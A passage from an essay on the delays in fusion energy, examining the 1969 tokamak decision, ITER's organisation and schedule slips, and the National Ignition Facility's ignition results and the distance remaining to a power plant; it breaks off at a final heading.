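Some of these engineering problems, such as protecting the wall from neutrons, are harder in a tokamak than in some other machines. Some people therefore blame the delay on the early choice of the tokamak. Around 1970, many magnetic fusion laboratories switched to it before anyone had thoroughly tested the other designs. They switched because of one set of measurements made in Moscow in 1969.

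### Why the plasmas of the 1960s leaked

In theory, a strong magnetic field should hold a plasma well. A charged particle circles a field line and moves sideways only when it collides with another particle. In a field of reactor strength, each sideways step is about a centimetre for a deuterium nucleus and less than a millimetre for an electron, according to *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001). A particle should therefore need a great many collisions to reach the wall.

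Most ring-shaped machines lost their plasma much faster than this. The losses roughly followed a formula named after the physicist David Bohm, in which the confinement time depends on the magnetic field B and the electron temperature T:

Bohm time ∝ B ÷ T

Under the losses that researchers called Bohm diffusion, raising the plasma's temperature tenfold cuts its confinement time to a tenth, so the triple product does not improve. Researchers found these losses in Princeton's early stellarators and again in Model C, a large stellarator that started up in 1962. Fusion Energy Base's *Model C* notes that the machine never reached the temperature and confinement its designers expected. Many researchers feared that the losses were universal, in which case no ring-shaped machine would make a practical reactor.

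Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet fusion programme, saw no reason to treat the stellarator's failure as a law of nature. In 1965 he reported that his tokamaks held plasma for almost ten times the Bohm time. Lyman Spitzer, the inventor of the stellarator, replied that this did not yet disprove Bohm diffusion. Artsimovich's figure rose to 30 times the Bohm time in 1968 and 100 times by the spring of 1969. According to Tuck and Lubkin's *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research* (1969), physicists generally thought a reactor would be feasible at 100 to 1,000 Bohm times.

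### The laser in Moscow

Artsimovich presented his strongest results at a conference in Novosibirsk in August 1968. He announced that electrons in his T-3 and TM-3 tokamaks had reached more than 10 million degrees and that the plasma had held that heat for 10 to 20 milliseconds. Princeton's stellarator had never exceeded one million degrees or one millisecond, according to ITER's *August 1968*.

Mel Gottlieb, the director of the Princeton laboratory, told Artsimovich that this was impossible and that he must have measured runaway electrons. The electric field that drives a tokamak's current can accelerate a few electrons to very high speeds, and an instrument that responds mainly to them makes the whole plasma look hotter than it is. British scientists working on ZETA ten years earlier had similarly mistaken a few fast nuclei for a hot plasma.

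Artsimovich suggested that Bas Pease, who directed the Culham Laboratory in England, send a team to check. Culham had spent five years developing a suitable technique, Thomson scattering. The operator fires a laser through the plasma, and the electrons scatter a little of the light. Electrons moving towards the detector shorten the light's wavelength, and those moving away lengthen it. *A New Method for the Determination of Plasma Electron Temperature and Density* (Hughes, 1962) described how to get the temperature from the spread of wavelengths and the relative density from the brightness. The spread grows with the square root of the temperature, so a plasma at 10 million degrees gives about three times the spread of one at 1 million. A few runaway electrons make little difference, because ordinary electrons scatter nearly all the light.

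Five people from Culham set up 5 tonnes of equipment in Moscow in the spring of 1969. They had to open T-3's vessel to fit windows and mount the laser away from vibration. By early August they had fired the laser into 88 plasma shots, and most of the temperatures were around 10 million degrees, according to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3*, published by Peacock and colleagues in *Nature* that November, reported electron temperatures from 100 eV to 1 keV (about 1 to 12 million degrees) and densities of 1 to 3 × 10¹⁹ per cubic metre. The results agreed with those of other methods wherever direct comparison was possible.

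The laser measurements confirmed the temperature but did not directly show how long the plasma kept its heat. Wurzel and Hsu later put T-3's energy confinement time at 3 milliseconds, well below the figure from Novosibirsk, although the two figures may not refer to quite the same quantity. Even the lower figure was three times Princeton's best confinement time.

### How quickly laboratories switched

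Princeton stopped Model C in 1969 and rebuilt it as a tokamak. Bushnell, Grove and Joyce (1971) titled their account *Princeton's Symmetrical Tokamak from Proposal to Plasma in 8 Months*. The rebuilt machine soon matched T-3, and other laboratories in the United States, France, Japan and Germany took up tokamaks. Shafranov and colleagues report that by 1970 a number of American and European laboratories were closing down other lines of research.

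The evidence left sceptics little to object to. Artsimovich had claimed a specific temperature, Gottlieb had offered a specific alternative explanation, and the laser measurement could show which was right. The British team belonged to a rival programme and brought its own instrument, so Soviet optimism or faulty Soviet equipment could not explain the result. T-3 was about ten times hotter than Princeton's stellarator, so even a fairly large measurement error would not have changed the conclusion. Princeton then obtained similar results with its own machine.

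All this showed that a tokamak could hold a much hotter plasma than the stellarators of the day, but not that it would make the best power station or that improved versions of the other designs would fail.

### What the field gave up

Artsimovich himself had recommended a slower and broader approach. Shortly before the British results, he told Gloria Lubkin that if he were advising the US government, he would wait a year or two to be sure of the tokamak findings. He wanted "peaceful co-existence" between different designs, with each country specialising in what it did best. His suggested priorities for American research began with the theta pinch, in which a rapidly rising magnetic field squeezes plasma in a tube, and did not include the tokamak. The British measurements then removed some of the uncertainty behind his caution, but they did not address his reasons for dividing the work between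 countries.

The history of T-3 also supports keeping several designs going. Spitzer's stellarator drew the most attention at the 1958 Geneva conference, and afterwards Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Moscow institute, pressed the T-3 team to build a stellarator instead. Two of the institute's theorists compared the designs and argued that a tokamak had a wider chamber for its length, which kept more of the plasma away from the walls, and could carry a larger current, then the only way to heat the plasma. Their argument saved T-3; if the institute had followed the leading opinion of 1958 and built a stellarator, the British would have had no T-3 to measure in 1969.

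The most expensive alternative that the field abandoned was the Mirror Fusion Test Facility, MFTF-B, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Construction of the original version began in 1977, and good results from a smaller experiment led the designers to enlarge it. According to the laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*, the finished machine cost $372 million and had a vacuum vessel 58 metres long and the largest set of superconducting magnets in the world. Karpenko (1983) expected its results in 1986, converted to their deuterium-tritium equivalent, to come close to the Lawson condition for breakeven.

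Karpenko, Kozman and Zbasnik report in *Structural aspects of MFTF-B integrated system tests* that engineers tested MFTF-B's systems at full operating levels, but without plasma. The Department of Energy then shut the machine down in February 1986, as soon as it was complete, so the department never got the result of the large test of the mirror design it had paid for.

Accounts differ on why the department mothballed MFTF-B, a mirror machine. *Fusion's $372-million mothball* (1987), an article in *Science*, blames budget restrictions, while The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* says the department preferred "more promising tokamak designs". A former tokamak physicist who writes the blog LastTechAge denies that mirrors lost to tokamaks on performance and says "that competition never happened". These accounts are compatible. The American fusion budget was falling, and a department that could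 not afford to run both kinds of machine kept the one with better results so far. A shortage of money may therefore have done as much damage here as a premature choice. Nor had the United States settled entirely on the tokamak in 1970, since it later spent roughly a year's magnetic fusion budget on MFTF-B.

Stellarators fell behind for other reasons too. Shafranov and colleagues attribute their slow progress to their greater complexity and the failure of the early experiments. Daniel Jassby, who worked at the Princeton laboratory until 1998, is harsher in a letter to Princeton's alumni magazine. He points out that the Department of Energy later gave American stellarators another chance by paying for new ones, and he calls their results lacklustre at best. He wrote the letter after the department cancelled NCSX, a complex stellarator at Princeton, in 2008, but seven years before the largest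 modern stellarator produced its first plasma.

### Whether the tokamak earned its lead

Defenders of the choice can point out that tokamaks set every new record for the triple product between 1969 and 1984, raising it nearly 6,000-fold. The leaders of competing programmes also came to support tokamaks. Physics Today (1974) reported that former sceptics, including Gottlieb and Livermore's fusion director, Fowler, endorsed the American decision that year to go ahead with TFTR, the large Princeton tokamak. Fowler's laboratory was the American centre for mirrors, so he had little to gain from a larger tokamak programme.

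Dividing the money more evenly would probably have slowed the tokamak. Each new generation of machines cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the American programme could not afford its next tokamak even after it gave up magnetic mirrors. If fusion makes progress only above some minimum level of funding, the complaint about early commitment is weaker, because splitting the same total budget among three designs might have left all of them below that minimum.

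The argument for concentrating on tokamaks was stronger in 1970 than later. Tokamak progress slowed from the mid-1980s, so further spending bought smaller improvements. MFTF-B, the main American alternative, closed at about the same time. Officials could not have known about the slowdown in 1986, because TFTR and JET had not yet produced their best results. But by the late 1990s it was clear, and the case for paying for a second design was better than it had been for decades.

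### The return of the stellarator

Wendelstein 7-X, the German stellarator, is the best evidence that the field dismissed a good design. Its magnetic field comes from 50 superconducting coils with shapes so complex that designers needed supercomputers to calculate them, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Ten years of Wendelstein 7-X* (2025). Nobody could have designed this machine in 1969, so the switch to tokamaks explains only part of the stellarator's long delay.

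Wendelstein 7-X's first plasma, in December 2015, lasted a tenth of a second at a million degrees. In May 2025 the machine held its highest triple product for 43 seconds, while an injector fired in about 90 pellets of frozen hydrogen to replace lost fuel. In early June the institute announced that this beat all tokamaks over long durations. At the end of June it added a correction to the announcement, *Wendelstein 7-X sets new performance records in fusion research* (2025), after members of the JET team told it of unpublished results that were about as good and lasted up to 60 seconds. The institute now calls the two machines joint leaders, but points out that JET had three times the plasma volume, which makes high performance easier to reach. Over a few seconds, tokamaks are still well ahead.

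Wendelstein 7-X remains far from the conditions a power plant needs. Its nuclei have reached about 40 million degrees, while plant designers usually aim for 150 million. Its plasma pressure has reached 3 per cent of the magnetic pressure, and the institute expects a plant to need 4 to 5 per cent. *Pellet-Size Scaling of Quasi-Steady-State Plasma Performance in Wendelstein 7-X* (2026) reports that performance stops improving after several pellets. Larger pellets might raise that limit, since they went with more stored energy in experiments where pellet size happened to vary. The machine is running again until mid-December 2026, and its team hopes for plasmas lasting more than 500 seconds, according to Xataka's *Europa vuelve a poner a prueba una de sus grandes apuestas*. The longer-term target is 30 minutes.

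The United States is also paying attention to stellarators again. In May 2026 the Department of Energy announced a ten-year agreement to work on Germany's W7-X, according to Nuclear News' *DOE announces 10-year partnership on W7-X stellarator* (2026).

A stellarator has matched JET over tens of seconds with a third of its volume, which suggests that the design was much better than it appeared from Model C. Researchers in 1969 were right that Model C performed badly, but its failure was weaker evidence against stellarators in general than many of them assumed.

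Other designs that private companies have revived are much further behind. TAE Technologies works on the field-reversed configuration, in which currents in the plasma create much of the field that holds it. Wurzel and Hsu believe that its C-2W machine was the first of this type to reach an electron temperature of about 1 keV, which the British team had measured in T-3 more than fifty years earlier. General Fusion used explosives to compress a plasma, and in its best experiment the density rose nearly 200-fold. But the nuclei warmed only from 600 to 629 eV, and the electrons did not warm because they lost heat faster than the compression could add it. These results could mean that the designs are worse than the tokamak, or that they have had far less money and time.

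### What nobody can know

To measure what the field lost by choosing the tokamak, a historian would need to know how far the other designs would have got with more money and how much tokamak progress would have slowed with less. Neither case was tested. Karpenko's forecast for MFTF-B is weak evidence of how far mirrors would have got, because it assumed an improvement of more than tenfold over earlier mirrors. A similar forecast that TFTR would reach breakeven proved far too optimistic.

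The later success of the stellarator does not settle the question either, because it came partly from tokamak research. Shafranov and colleagues describe the tokamak as an icebreaker that cleared the way for other magnetic machines. Without it, stellarator researchers might have had more money but less knowledge of how hot plasmas behave. Similarly, if a modern mirror machine reached the performance that Karpenko expected of MFTF-B, it would show that the design can work, but it would use magnets, computers and plasma theory that Livermore did not have in 1986.

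## The view that ITER's organisation caused the delay

Governments that had settled on the tokamak agreed to build the next large one, ITER, together. Each new schedule has put its start eight to ten years away. Critics blame the members' decision to make a central organisation responsible for the machine while keeping control of most of the money and the factories themselves.

### What ITER is for and who builds it

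ITER's main goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power at a scientific gain of at least 10, in pulses of 400 seconds, though it will not generate electricity. Later it should run continuously at a gain of at least 5. ITER (2024) also lists the less famous goal of showing that all the systems of an industrial-scale fusion machine work together.

ITER's seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The EU bears about 45 per cent of the cost and the others about 9 per cent each, according to Capital's *Comisia Europeană*. The members pay only about a tenth of this in cash. They supply the rest as finished components, which each member orders from its own industry through an office called a Domestic Agency. The ITER Organization, the central body in France, assembles the components.

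The core of the machine shows how finely the members divided the work. It is a ring of nine wedge-shaped sector modules, each more than 16 metres tall and weighing about 1,100 tonnes. Each module contains a section of the vacuum vessel (the steel chamber that will hold the plasma), a thermal shield and two magnet coils. For module 7, South Korea made the vessel section and the shield panels, while Europe and Japan supplied the coils, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Record performance brings ITER assembly back on track*.

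Members accept this complexity because it gives their own companies experience in advanced manufacturing. But it also means the ITER Organization cannot simply take an order away from a slow factory. Europe was originally responsible for seven vessel sections and South Korea for two, and moving two of Europe's to South Korea took a separate agreement in 2016 (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026)). The five that Europe kept took 16 years to make. The ITER agreement also gives members no way to expel another member, which is why Russia still takes part despite European sanctions. This has kept the project together through a war, but it also removes the strongest threat against a member that delivers late.

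### How far the dates have moved

The table follows the timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. It uses 2016, the start date until 2011, as the date the members expected when they signed the agreement in 2006.

| Schedule | Start of operation | Years away | Deuterium-tritium operation | Years away | Cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
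| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | None given | – | €5 billion (made in 2001) |
| 2011 | 2019 | 8 | None given | – | About €15 billion (made in 2010) |
| 2012 | 2020 | 8 | None given | – | None given |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 | 2035 | 19 | None given |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 | 2039 | 15 | €5 billion extra |

On these figures, the start date moved back 18 years in 18 years, a slip rate of 1. ITER was ten years from starting both when the members signed the agreement and in 2024. The original start date is somewhat uncertain, because World Nuclear News gives it as 2018, which would lower the slip rate to 0.89.

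The date for deuterium-tritium operation matters more, because those experiments will test the gain. It moved only four years between 2016 and 2024, a slip rate of 0.5. If it kept slipping at that rate, the 15 years remaining in 2024 would become 30, and deuterium-tritium operation would begin in 2054. A single revision is weak evidence for such a projection.

The two rates differ so much partly because "start" now means something different. The "first plasma" planned for 2025 would have been a brief test with hydrogen at a current of 100,000 amperes, compared with ITER's full current of 15 million. The machine would have lacked its divertor and the blocks that shield the vessel, and engineers would have spent the next eight years adding parts in four stages. Under the 2024 plan, the machine will already have those parts when it starts in 2034, and 27 months of research will follow. Full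 current has moved from 2033 to 2036, a slip rate of 0.38.

Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general since October 2022, called the abandoned first plasma "rather symbolic". He had an obvious reason to play down a milestone his project was about to miss. But the 2016 plan supports his description, since it scheduled first plasma eight years before full current. A headline about a ten-year delay and an official statement about a delay of three or four years can therefore both be accurate.

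The deuterium-tritium milestone may have become easier. According to Becoulet (2024), in *The ITER Project*, the first phase with that fuel will aim for the full gain of 10 but expose the machine to only about 1 per cent of the neutrons in its specification. Measurements from that phase should help persuade the regulator to allow the remaining exposure. Becoulet, ITER's chief scientist, presented this as new in the 2024 plan, so the four-year slip probably understates the delay to full operation.

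### Why nobody knows the cost

ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* explains that most of the governments that supply components do not have to publish what they paid for them. The extra €5 billion announced in 2024 covers the ITER Organization's own costs, and the members were still reviewing it. Barabaschi declined to estimate a total cost.

Journalists have filled the gap with different totals. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) repeats a figure of €22 billion from the trade news service NucNet. Soha's *Nga mang "báu vật công nghệ" dài 33km* (2026) gives €23.6 billion, citing Engineering News. Adding the 2024 increase to the 2010 estimate would give €20 billion, but one of those figures covers the whole project and the other covers only the central body. All three totals are at least four times the 2001 estimate,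 but they are too uncertain to support a precise rate of cost growth.

### What went wrong

Some of the delay came before anyone had made a part. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to pursue fusion together in 1985, but the partners took 21 years to reach a treaty. After they designed the machine, the United States withdrew over its €10 billion price, and the remaining partners produced a cheaper design. They then spent 18 months deadlocked over where to build it. That deadlock is the clearest case of delay through organisation, because no technical problem caused it.

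In 2014, with construction under way, an independent report found the project in "a malaise" and recommended an overhaul of its management, according to Physics World's timeline. By then the start date had moved from 2016 to 2020.

The most damaging faults were in the steelwork. Workers spent 18 months assembling the first sector module, number 6, and lowered it into the assembly pit in May 2022. Engineers then found that the vessel sections had misshapen edges where welders would join them, and that the pipes that cool the thermal shields had cracks. They lifted the module out in July 2023 and spent about another six months taking it apart, according to Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026).

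Correcting the edges took three years. Workers also replaced about 11 kilometres of pipe in which corrosion and stress had together caused microscopic cracks (OKDiario's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026)). The next module went into the pit in April 2025, nearly three years after the first. Because the pace of the whole project depends on assembling these modules, the defects could account for most of the four years that deuterium-tritium operation has slipped since 2016.

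The French nuclear regulator also halted assembly briefly in early 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding. The pandemic closed factories, held up shipping and made inspections harder. But it cannot have caused the delays of 2011, 2012 and 2016, and it probably did not cause most of the nine years added to the start date in 2024. By October 2020, only months after the first lockdowns, ITER was already telling the public that it could not meet the 2025 date.

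ITER's leaders accept part of the blame. Their official account attributes the 2024 delay partly to optimistic planning and to quality problems in "design, manufacturing, and project culture". Barabaschi told reporters that some of the difficulties "could have been foreseen a little bit better" (Science|Business, *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*, 2024). Admissions against the speaker's interest are usually strong evidence, but these are somewhat weaker because Barabaschi had been in charge for under two years and was mostly describing his predecessors' mistakes.

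None of this proves that in-kind supply caused the defects. Misshapen edges are to be expected when several factories in two regions make sections of a single ring and a separate body has to fit them together. An owner that paid the factories directly could have withheld payment until the shape was right. The cracked pipes are harder to blame on the division of work, because they failed through corrosion rather than a poor fit between members' parts. A company with a single supplier could have had the same problem, although it might have noticed sooner.

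### Whether any organisation would have done better

ITER's managers answer that nobody has built such a machine before. It has nearly ten times the volume and weight of the largest existing tokamaks. Its main set of magnets weighs more than 6,000 tonnes and will store 41 gigajoules of energy. The previous record-holding magnet system, at the CERN particle physics laboratory near Geneva, weighs 370 tonnes and stores about 1.1 gigajoules. A schedule for such a machine is largely guesswork, and most surprises during construction cause delays.

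The argument is sound, but the record only partly supports it. ITER itself gives the magnets as an example of an unprecedented component, yet all of these large coils had reached the site by July 2024. ITER's annual report for 2023 described quality problems in the vessel sections and the cooling pipes. The vessel sections are also unusual, as they are 440-tonne double-walled steel structures that need millimetre precision, but cooling pipes are much more familiar technology.

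One American laboratory runs the National Ignition Facility, with no foreign partners to supply its parts, yet the facility reached ignition twelve years after its first target date. A single owner therefore does not guarantee punctuality. However, the laboratory had a working machine and needed years of experiments to make the fuel ignite, while all of ITER's delay so far has come from designing and building the machine. ITER's plasma could still cause further delays. SPARC, a large tokamak built by one company that chooses its own suppliers, will be a closer comparison when it starts.

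### What changed after 2022

ITER provides a partial test of this view, because its management changed while the machine, the members and the in-kind system stayed the same. In *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, Barabaschi (2025) lists a reorganisation, changes to major contracts, better relations with the regulator and the repair of key components. He credits these reforms with an unprecedented improvement in the project's efficiency.

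Assembly has gone well since then. Teams installed the first of the new run of modules in April 2025, three weeks early. In November 2025 the ITER Council, through which the members oversee the project, noted that work was somewhat ahead of schedule and had cost less than planned in both 2024 and 2025 (ITER (2025)). The sixth module was in place by 28 July 2026, almost six months early, and the last vessel section reached the site on 2 October. On 25 and 26 November crews lowered the seventh module between two already in place, with as little as 48 millimetres to spare at the sides. It took 5.3 months from the start of assembly to installation, the shortest time so far, according to IT之家's *全球最大“人造太阳”第 7 个真空室模块吊装就位，安装进度超四分之三*, whereas assembly alone had taken 18 months for the sixth module.

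Relations with the regulator have improved too. By June 2026 it had agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which ITER (2026) expects to save time and money.

Over about two years of work, the date for installing the last module has moved half a year earlier, from December 2027 to mid-2027. This is a slip rate of roughly −0.25, the first negative rate in ITER's history based on the dates given here. It suggests that management caused a good part of the earlier trouble, and that in-kind supply does not make delay inevitable.

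There are other ways to explain the improvement. Barabaschi's team wrote the 2024 schedule after finding the defects, so the schedule allowed for them and may have been easier to beat. The crews have also become quicker by repeating the same operation, and they probably would have under any management. Practice will help less with welding the nine modules into a sealed ring and fitting the parts inside it, because both tasks are new. ITER has not brought forward its official dates of 2034 and 2039.

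### How much of fusion's delay this can explain

ITER's organisation cannot be the reason for dates that passed before the members signed their treaty, such as Post's 1990 and Congress's 2000.

Its influence has grown since then because so much of the public effort now depends on one machine. Sibylle Günter, who directs the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, told Physics World in 2024 that she knew of no other project that would study the challenges as comprehensively in the foreseeable future. Each year of delay at ITER leaves demonstration plants without its results on burning plasma for another year.

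Even so, finishing ITER on time might not have brought commercial power much closer. Barabaschi told reporters that even if somebody proved fusion today, he would not expect its commercial use by 2040, because so many other technologies would be missing. He runs a public project that private companies claim they will overtake, so he has some incentive to doubt fast timetables. But if he is right, ITER can't be blamed for the whole wait, since it was never designed to provide several of those technologies.

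## The view that the 2022 ignition result was the turning point

While ITER's schedule was slipping, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) reached a goal that some physicists had thought it would never reach. Its shot of 5 December 2022 released more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. Jennifer Granholm, then US Energy Secretary, called this a huge step towards commercial fusion within a decade, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. On this view, physicists have shown that they can ignite fuel in a laboratory, only engineering remains, and fusion's past missed deadlines should count for less.

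NIF is a good test of that argument because its supporters promised ignition by a definite date and NIF achieved it ten years late.

### How a shot works

Each shot starts as a laser pulse of about a billionth of a joule. Amplifiers raise it to 4 megajoules of infrared light in 192 beams, and optics near the target convert this to about 2 megajoules of ultraviolet, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025). The beams pass through holes at both ends of a hohlraum, a gold-lined metal can about a centimetre long. They heat its inner walls to more than 3 million °C, which makes the walls give off X-rays.

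A capsule about 2 millimetres across hangs inside the can, usually a diamond shell with frozen deuterium and tritium on its inner surface. As the X-rays blast away the outside of the shell, the rest collapses at about 400 kilometres a second and squeezes the gas at the centre into a hot spot, where fusion begins. Helium nuclei from these first reactions heat the colder fuel around the hot spot until it fuses too.

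Very little of the laser's energy reaches the fuel. *Energy Principles of Scientific Breakeven in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Hurricane, Callahan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about half ends up in the walls of the can and about a third escapes through the holes as radiation. The capsule absorbs 10 to 15 per cent, and most of that goes into blasting off the shell. In the December 2022 shot, 2.05 megajoules of laser light put only 0.019 megajoules into the fuel.

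That small amount was enough because hotter fuel fuses much faster. Between 3.5 and 6.5 keV, the reaction rate rises roughly as the 3.6th power of temperature. A hot spot that is 10 per cent hotter therefore produces about 40 per cent more fusion power, which heats it further. If the fuel loses heat faster than fusion supplies it, the reaction dies out. Otherwise the output grows explosively, so a slightly better implosion can release many times more energy.

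### The missed deadline and the late success

NIF cost $3.5 billion and began operating in March 2009. In early 2010, Livermore's scientists talked of igniting a target with 1.2 to 1.3 megajoules of laser energy (Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*). But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that the first attempt, due late that year, was unlikely to succeed (Laser Focus World's *New US GAO report criticizes NIF program*).

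The ignition campaign ended on 30 September 2012 without ignition. By then the laser had reached 1.8 megajoules, well above what Livermore had thought necessary, but the targets had achieved only about a tenth of ignition conditions, according to the American Nuclear Society. Hurricane (2024), a Livermore physicist, writes that the campaign's implosions should have released more than 1 megajoule but released about 2.5 kilojoules, a shortfall of at least 400-fold. A panel of outside experts found too many uncertainties to predict whether NIF would ever succeed.

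In May 2016 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that pays for NIF, published another review. Its reviewers wrote that the question was "if" NIF could reach ignition in its existing form, "not when". They knew of no target design that would guarantee it, and they blamed the failed campaign partly on simulations that left out necessary physics. The NNSA's new goal for 2020 was to find out whether NIF could ignite at all, according to Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016). Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion at the US Naval Research Laboratory, said the review vindicated his 1995 prediction that instabilities and stray magnetic fields would prevent the symmetrical implosions ignition needs.

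Anyone who judged NIF by its target gain would have agreed with him for another five years. The gain was 0.008 in September 2013 and only 0.031 in January 2018, about a thirtieth of what NIF needed. Ignition looked much closer by a measure more directly tied to the physics, the fuel's pressure multiplied by its confinement time. *Progress towards achieving ignition on the National Ignition Facility*, a 2019 tutorial talk, estimated that this product had to rise by only 30 per cent to reach the threshold. Target gain made ignition look remote because it stays low until self-heating takes over.

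Target gain, the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy delivered, rose from 0.09 in February 2021 to 0.72 that August, in a shot that released 1.3 megajoules. That shot was the first laboratory experiment to pass a version of the Lawson condition for ignition (Abu-Shawareb, Acree and Adams, 2022, *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment*). The December 2022 shot released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, which met the stricter test of a target gain above 1.

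The record yield is now 8.6 megajoules, from a shot in April 2025. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's annual report gives a laser energy of 2.08 megajoules and a gain of 4.13 for that shot. Gordon Brunton, who directs NIF, gives 2.05 megajoules and a gain of 4.2 in *National Ignition Facility Update* (2026). The gains differ slightly, only because the laser energy figures do.

### What changed in the design

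Livermore's first capsules were made of plastic and designed to compress the fuel as much as possible. But the conference talk *Ignition at NIF* explains that small flaws in the shell grew as it collapsed, the implosions were lopsided, and plastic mixed into the hot spot. Hurricane and colleagues calculate that a badly contaminated hot spot loses more energy as X-rays, and so needs about 13 per cent more energy from the implosion to ignite.

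Livermore's physicists first strengthened the opening part of the laser pulse, which made the implosion more stable but reduced compression somewhat. They then switched the capsule material from plastic to diamond and made the capsule larger so it would absorb more energy. They also shortened the coast time, the interval between the end of the laser pulse and peak compression, so the X-rays pushed the shell for longer. Larger capsules and longer pulses make it harder to keep the implosion round. The team partly corrected the lopsidedness by transferring energy between laser beams where they cross.

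The final adjustments before August 2021 were small. The team narrowed the holes in the can from 3.64 to 3.1 millimetres, which cut their area by 27 per cent and kept more of the radiation inside. It also made the capsule 50 micrometres smaller. For the December 2022 shot, it used a thicker capsule and slightly more laser energy.

Much of the improvement since then has come from better capsules. In July 2023 Livermore repeated the 2022 shot with a cleaner capsule and got 3.88 megajoules. The capsules are made of diamond containing some tungsten, which stops the most penetrating X-rays from heating the fuel too early. Livermore used to put the tungsten in a layer with sharp edges, which encouraged mixing. Hohenberger, Clark and colleagues report in *Demonstration of mix mitigation and record performance using continuous dopant targets* that making the tungsten concentration rise and fall smoothly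 doubled the yield relative to a comparison shot. A Russian news article, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), puts the improvement at up to 2.2 times.

Results still vary widely from shot to shot. The improved capsule released 5.0 megajoules in February 2025. The record shot in April used the same design, with a better-made target and better laser delivery. A power plant would need nearly all its targets to perform as well as the best one.

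### From target gain to a power plant

Reports of the 2022 result often described it as "net energy", which was true only at the target. The ratio of output to input depends on where the input is measured, as these figures for the December 2022 shot show.

| Energy counted as input | Amount (megajoules) | Fusion energy ÷ input |
|---|---|---|
| Energy that reached the fuel | 0.019 | 160 |
| Energy the capsule absorbed | 0.26 | 12 |
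| Laser light delivered to the target | 2.05 | 1.5 |
| Electricity for the laser | About 300 | 0.01 |

In slides for a university talk, Hurricane says the laser's capacitor banks take in 300 to 400 megajoules of electricity. Even the record shot produced heat equal to only 2 to 3 per cent of that. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025), which promotes a rival machine, gives a similar figure of 1.6 per cent for NIF ignition.

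NIF's designers were not trying to build an efficient laser, so a power plant could do much better. Suppose its laser turned 10 per cent of the electricity it used into light on the target. Each megajoule of light would then take 10 megajoules of electricity. If the plant could spare a quarter of its output for the laser, it would have to generate 40 megajoules. At 40 per cent conversion from heat to electricity, that requires 100 megajoules of fusion energy, so the target gain must be 100:

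0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25 × target gain = 1

A laser with 20 per cent efficiency would halve the required gain to 50. *Driver at 10 MJ and 1 shot/30min for inertial confinement fusion* (2024) puts the required gain at 30 to 100 and argues that NIF's layout and laser energy make even a gain of 30 hard to reach.

The gain from NIF's best shot would have to be 24 times higher to reach 100, and refining the present capsule can't close that gap. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the best shots burn nearly 12 per cent of their fuel. Even if the record shot had burned all its fuel, it would have yielded about 72 megajoules, a gain of about 35. A plant needs a target that burns more fuel for each megajoule of laser light.

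It also needs a great many targets. With 2 megajoules of light on each one and a gain of 100, the plant in this example would have 60 megajoules of electricity, or about 17 kilowatt-hours, left to sell after each shot. To sell 600 megawatts, it would have to fire ten times a second and use 864,000 targets a day. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, each shot would earn $1.67, which would have to cover the target and all the plant's other costs. At NIF, a team may need several months to alter the can.

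### A machine for weapons research

NIF's main job is to help maintain American nuclear weapons without explosive tests, so its managers are not trying to solve most of these problems. Its shots recreate some of the conditions inside a nuclear explosion, which is useful even if nobody ever generates electricity with lasers. In October 2025, for example, Livermore exposed plutonium from an old warhead core and from a newly made one to the neutrons from a 3.6-megajoule shot, to help check whether the W87-1 warhead would survive a nuclear attack.

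Livermore has also temporarily cut the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules because debris was damaging the optics. Brunton attributes the damage to delayed funding for refurbishment. In February 2026, he expected to repair the 32 worst beamlines and return to 2.05 megajoules that summer, and to consider 2.2 megajoules the following year.

A larger upgrade would raise the laser energy to 2.6 megajoules. In April 2026 NNSA (2026) approved the conceptual design and justified the project by the needs of the weapons stockpile. Brunton expects the upgraded laser to start in 2032 if it is funded, with yields above 30 megajoules. This prediction deserves more trust than Livermore's predictions for 2012, which were too high by a factor of hundreds, because it extrapolates from targets that already ignite. A yield of 30 megajoules would still be a gain of only about 12. Brunton's plan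 includes a successor in the 2040s with yields above 200 megajoules, also for weapons research.

Livermore began planning a power plant in 2008, in a project called Laser Inertial Fusion Energy (LIFE) that proposed efficient diode lasers and mass-produced targets. One version surrounded the fusion chamber with nuclear fuel, so that fission would multiply the energy and the targets could have a lower gain. In 2010 Livermore hoped that LIFE would produce commercial power in the 2020s, before ITER was running. The project ended in 2013, the year after NIF missed its deadline. In 2025 Livermore began a broader effort, launching an institute to work on fusion energy with companies and universities, according to *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026).

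### Whether ignition set a date for electricity

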